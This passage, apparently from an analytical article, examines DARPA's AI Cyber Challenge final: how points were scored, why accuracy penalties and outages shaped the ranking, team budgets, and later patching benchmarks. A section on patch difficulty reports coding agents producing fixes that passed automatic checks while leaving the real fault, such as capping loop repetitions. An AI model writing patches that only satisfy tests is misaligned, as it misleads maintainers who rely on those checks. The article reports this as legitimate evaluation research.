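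Other designs did well too. Woeste credits the fuzzing-centred 42-b3yond-6ug with twelve vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other software. Team Atlanta found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and nine of the 25 had fixes. These numbers cannot be used to rank the methods, because the teams chose their own targets and had no common time limit or budget. They do make it unlikely that FuzzingBrain's success depended on planted bugs. But Woeste describes FuzzingBrain's current system as "AI-assisted fuzzing", so its success may not be due to the language models alone.

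## The case that scoring, budgets and reliability decided the result

PoVs accounted for only 29% of the points the seven finalists scored, according to figures from Zhang and colleagues. Patches accounted for 42%, bundles for 26% and judgements of bug reports for 3%. All seven systems used language models to write patches, whatever method they used to find bugs. A team's ranking could therefore depend on factors that had little to do with fuzzing.

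### How the points added up

Under DARPA's rules for the final, a PoV was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a correct judgement of a bug report up to 1. Each value fell steadily to half by the deadline. A bundle that correctly linked a PoV and a patch earned an extra half of their combined value, plus up to 3 points if it also included one of the circulated reports. A wrong link made the bundle's value negative. DARPA then multiplied each team's total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions among those that counted.

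Suppose a system submits a PoV one hour into a six-hour challenge, a patch for the same bug after two hours, and a bundle linking them. The PoV earns 1.83 points, the patch 5 and the bundle 3.42, for a total of about 10.25. Another system patches the same bug after three hours but never triggers it, so it submits the patch without a PoV and earns 4.5 points.

A patch was worth three times as many points as a proof of vulnerability (PoV), but only a team with a PoV could collect the main bundle bonus. Without its PoV, the first system would have had 5 points instead of 10.25. A system that could recognise and fix bugs but not trigger them was therefore at a real disadvantage.

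If the first system also submits six patches that the organisers reject, only three of its nine submissions are correct, and its score falls from 10.25 points to about 8.2. But a single rejected patch would have lowered its score by only 0.04 points, so an extra patch worth 4.5 points was worth submitting even with a 1% chance of success. The penalty was much harsher on a system with few correct submissions. The second system, with one good no-proof patch and six rejected ones, would keep 2.1 of its 4.5 points.

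In the semifinal, DARPA had applied a diversity multiplier, which could double a team's score if its system found and patched many types of weakness in both languages. Each additional PoV also added less than the one before, while patches kept their full value. The final dropped both features. It also calculated accuracy separately for each challenge instead of once for the whole round, so a burst of bad submissions on one challenge could no longer reduce the points earned on others. Neither formula included a patch's effect on the software's speed, which DARPA considered in the final only as grounds for special recognition.

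### The ranking under other rules

The study's scores for each category already include the accuracy penalty, while Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give the scores without it.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | Reports judged | Bundles | Total before penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | 393.2 | 392.8 |
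| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | 227.0 | 210.7 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 220.0 | 219.4 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 167.2 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 136.0 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 105.4 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta wins under any of these rules, but the ranking below it changes. If only PoV points counted, the fuzzing-centred 42-b3yond-6ug would move from sixth to second, with 70.1 points after the penalty. It finished sixth because only four of its patches counted. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to a bug in the team's submission code, which the team discusses in an open letter.

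It is hard to know what 42-b3yond-6ug would have scored without that bug. If its patches and bundles had earned as much per PoV point as Trail of Bits' did, it would have scored about 300 and come second. At Shellphish's rate, it would have scored about 197 and come fourth. The lower figure may be closer, since the team had a single, fairly simple patching agent and skipped the projects' own tests. Even at that score, 42-b3yond-6ug, which searched mainly by fuzzing, would have finished ahead of the LLM-first Fuzzing Brain.

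The same team also did best at judging bug reports, the one task that a system could do entirely by reading code. It got 10 of the 13 right, mostly by asking a language model. Trail of Bits gave a verdict only when one of its own PoVs matched the report, so it judged just one. The task was worth at most 13 points, so it hardly affected the standings.

### Why the LLM-first teams lost the most to penalties

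Theori lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty and Fuzzing Brain lost 13.5, while no other team lost more than 1.2. Without the penalty, Theori would have finished seven points ahead of Trail of Bits instead of 8.7 behind, and would have won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. Trail of Bits suspected this before it had the detailed data, and called accuracy a "determining factor" in its second-place finish.

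Most of the damage came from incorrect patches. Zhang and colleagues count 63 patches from Theori, of which 32% were correct, and 60 from Fuzzing Brain, of which 23% were correct. Team Atlanta submitted 37, of which 84% were correct.

A patch marked "incorrect" may still have worked, because the organisers credited only the smallest set of patches that together fixed all the bugs a team had repaired, and counted the rest as wrong. A second working patch for the same bug therefore lowered a team's accuracy. The systems of Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug worked out such a minimal set before submitting. The other three systems did not, and they had the three largest penalties in proportion to their scores. One of them, Lacrosse, found its bugs by fuzzing and lost 10.7%, a larger share than either LLM-first team lost.

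This suggests poor deduplication, but the same three teams were also the only ones to submit no-proof patches. That practice is partly related to architecture, since a system that reads code for suspected bugs finds many it cannot trigger. The teams knew the risk and delayed these patches. Theori waited at least 45 minutes and required some success with ordinary patches first, Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse waited until the last half hour. Some of these patches succeeded, since three of the 11 patches for real Java bugs in Carney's slides had no PoV.

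Zhang and colleagues found that the bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and think the likely cause was generating patches in parallel without adequate checks for duplicates. That cannot fully explain Theori's case, because about 21 of its 55 counted PoVs failed to reproduce a crash, a problem unrelated to duplicates.

There is also some evidence that Theori's patching component was itself weak. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the patching components of the top three systems on C and C++ bugs from outside the competition. Each system received one bug at a time, along with an input that triggered it, so duplicates and missing PoVs could not affect the results. Theori's system fixed 29.6% of the bugs and Trail of Bits' fixed 42.7%, although both used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The systems were built for older models, which may have hurt one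 more than the other. Trail of Bits' patcher also relied on language models, so the difference is not evidence against using them to look for bugs.

### Whether the budgets held anyone back

The semifinal had tight limits, which Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* gives as four hours and $100 of model credits per challenge. Each system ran on three machines with 64 virtual processor cores each, had no internet access, and could not use custom models. Zhang and colleagues later gave their laboratory fuzzer 16 cores per harness, and at that rate the semifinal's 192 cores would have been enough for only 12 harnesses.

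For the final, each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in model credits, or about $1,600 and $940 for each of the 53 challenges, five of which were unscored. Teams chose their own machines and could use custom models with the organisers' approval, though only one team did. Internet access remained limited to approved services and whatever a system needed to build the software.

The table gives each team's spending, with the share of its allowance in brackets. The amounts come from Zhang and colleagues, and the cost per point comes from Trail of Bits.

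| Team | Computing | Language models | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 (87%) | $29,400 (59%) | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 (22%) | $21,100 (42%) | $181 |
| Theori | $20,300 (24%) | $11,500 (23%) | $151 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 (74%) | $12,200 (24%) | $490 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 (65%) | $2,900 (6%) | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 (46%) | $1,100 (2%) | $379 |
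| Lacrosse | $7,100 (8%) | $600 (1%) | $751 |

No team reached either limit, and five of the seven used less than a quarter of their model credits. The caps could still have had some influence. DARPA would not count anything a system submitted after overspending, so a careful team would leave a margin, and Team Atlanta may have been close enough to the computing limit for this to matter. Shellphish reported that it had configured its model budget incorrectly, so its low spending was partly accidental. Trail of Bits and Theori would presumably have spent more if their systems had kept working to the end.

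Ranking the teams by spending on models gives the same order as the final standings, except that Theori and Fuzzing Brain change places. But success also causes spending, because a system that finds more bugs has more patches to write, so the match doesn't show that spending more raised a team's score. 42-b3yond-6ug came second on PoV points after using 2% of its credits, which suggests that finding bugs in this competition didn't require heavy spending on models.

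### When the systems stopped

Trail of Bits' score stopped rising after the third of the final's seven phases, and Theori's after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues think the full scan of Wireshark in phase three probably caused both failures. The scan needed about a terabyte of disk space for compiled files, enough to crash a system that did not manage its disks carefully. According to its logs, Theori's system was still working on phase-one challenges during phase three. Lacrosse fared worst. Its main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered, and the system produced more than 1,200 PoVs, all for the same bug.

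Even Team Atlanta's winning system did nothing useful on the challenges based on Apache POI, which held seven of the 23 planted Java bugs, while continuing to report that it was running. But it kept scoring in every phase. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the team's patching system, lists operational robustness as one of the competition's demands.

Zhang and colleagues say that outages account for most of the 173-point gap between Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits. Nine planted bugs came after phase three, and the Wireshark scan held another six. If Trail of Bits scored nothing on these 15 bugs because of the outage, it would have needed to solve about ten of them to close half the gap, assuming it earned Team Atlanta's average of about nine points per vulnerability. That is plausible, since the organisers had meant most of the Wireshark bugs to be easy to find.

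But some of the lead must have another source. Nearly all the planted Java bugs came before either system stopped, and Team Atlanta scored 122.1 points in Java against Trail of Bits' 63.8. Theori's LLM-first system scored 106.3, fairly close to the winner, on this part of the final, which the later outages barely affected. Team Atlanta would probably have scored even higher without its failure on POI.

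### How hard the patches were

Patches and the bundles that depended on them made up two-thirds of all points, so the difficulty of the repairs matters. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted bugs to two fairly simple agents under laboratory conditions: Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and one of the eight patching agents in Team Atlanta's system. Claude Code fixed 33 bugs and Team Atlanta's agent fixed 31.

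Automatic checks alone would have counted many more patches as correct. Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed them and the other agent produced 57, but reviewers found that 38% and 46% of these, respectively, were wrong. Some patches capped the number of repetitions in an infinite loop without correcting the fault that caused it. One removed a crash in the image library libavif but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colour.

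The seven finalists together fixed 16 bugs that neither agent could fix. The agents fixed nine that no finalist did, and the researchers attribute most of the finalists' failures on these nine to missing proofs of vulnerability, overloaded schedulers and outages. In one case, building Wireshark took up most of the 30 minutes that Team Atlanta's system allowed per bug.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only basic techniques would have placed in the top three if it ran reliably. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If the 34 bugs that the laboratory fuzzer found and the 33 that Claude Code fixed were unrelated, about 18 bugs would have been both found and fixed. At 10.25 points for each of those and 1.83 for each of the other 16 PoVs, as in the worked example, the total is about 214, just above Theori's 210.7. Bugs that are easy to trigger may also be easier to repair,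 which would raise the total. But the laboratory fuzzer had an easier task than a competing system, which would have found fewer bugs.

Such a system would find vulnerabilities by fuzzing and patch them with a language model. If it could have come third, much of the difference between the finalists' scores reflects how well they ran familiar methods, and the contest was a poor test of more ambitious methods.

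### Tests since the competition

Shen and colleagues came closest to rerunning the competition, although they tested only patching. They chose 213 bugs whose correct fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report, then moved them into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code so that models could not reproduce memorized fixes. A patch had to stop related inputs from crashing the program, pass the project's tests and leave output on harmless inputs unchanged.

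Team Atlanta's system fixed 48.4% of the bugs, which puts the top three in the same order as in the final. But it had a budget of up to $20 per bug, while every other system had $5. OpenAI's general coding agent Codex did better than all three, with 59.2%. OpenHands, an open-source agent, fixed 42.3% with the older GPT-5, about as many as Trail of Bits' system did with a newer model. For patching at least, purpose-built systems seem to have lost much of their advantage. Raising the spending limit as much as fivefold barely helped, which fits with the finalists not using up their credits.

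A fair comparison of how the systems find bugs would require rerunning all seven on the final's challenges, with equal resources and enough disk space. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a framework that could do this. It runs the finalists' techniques on local machines, gives each system a fixed allowance of processors, memory and model spending, and can run the systems separately or let them share findings. Nobody appears to have published such a rerun yet.
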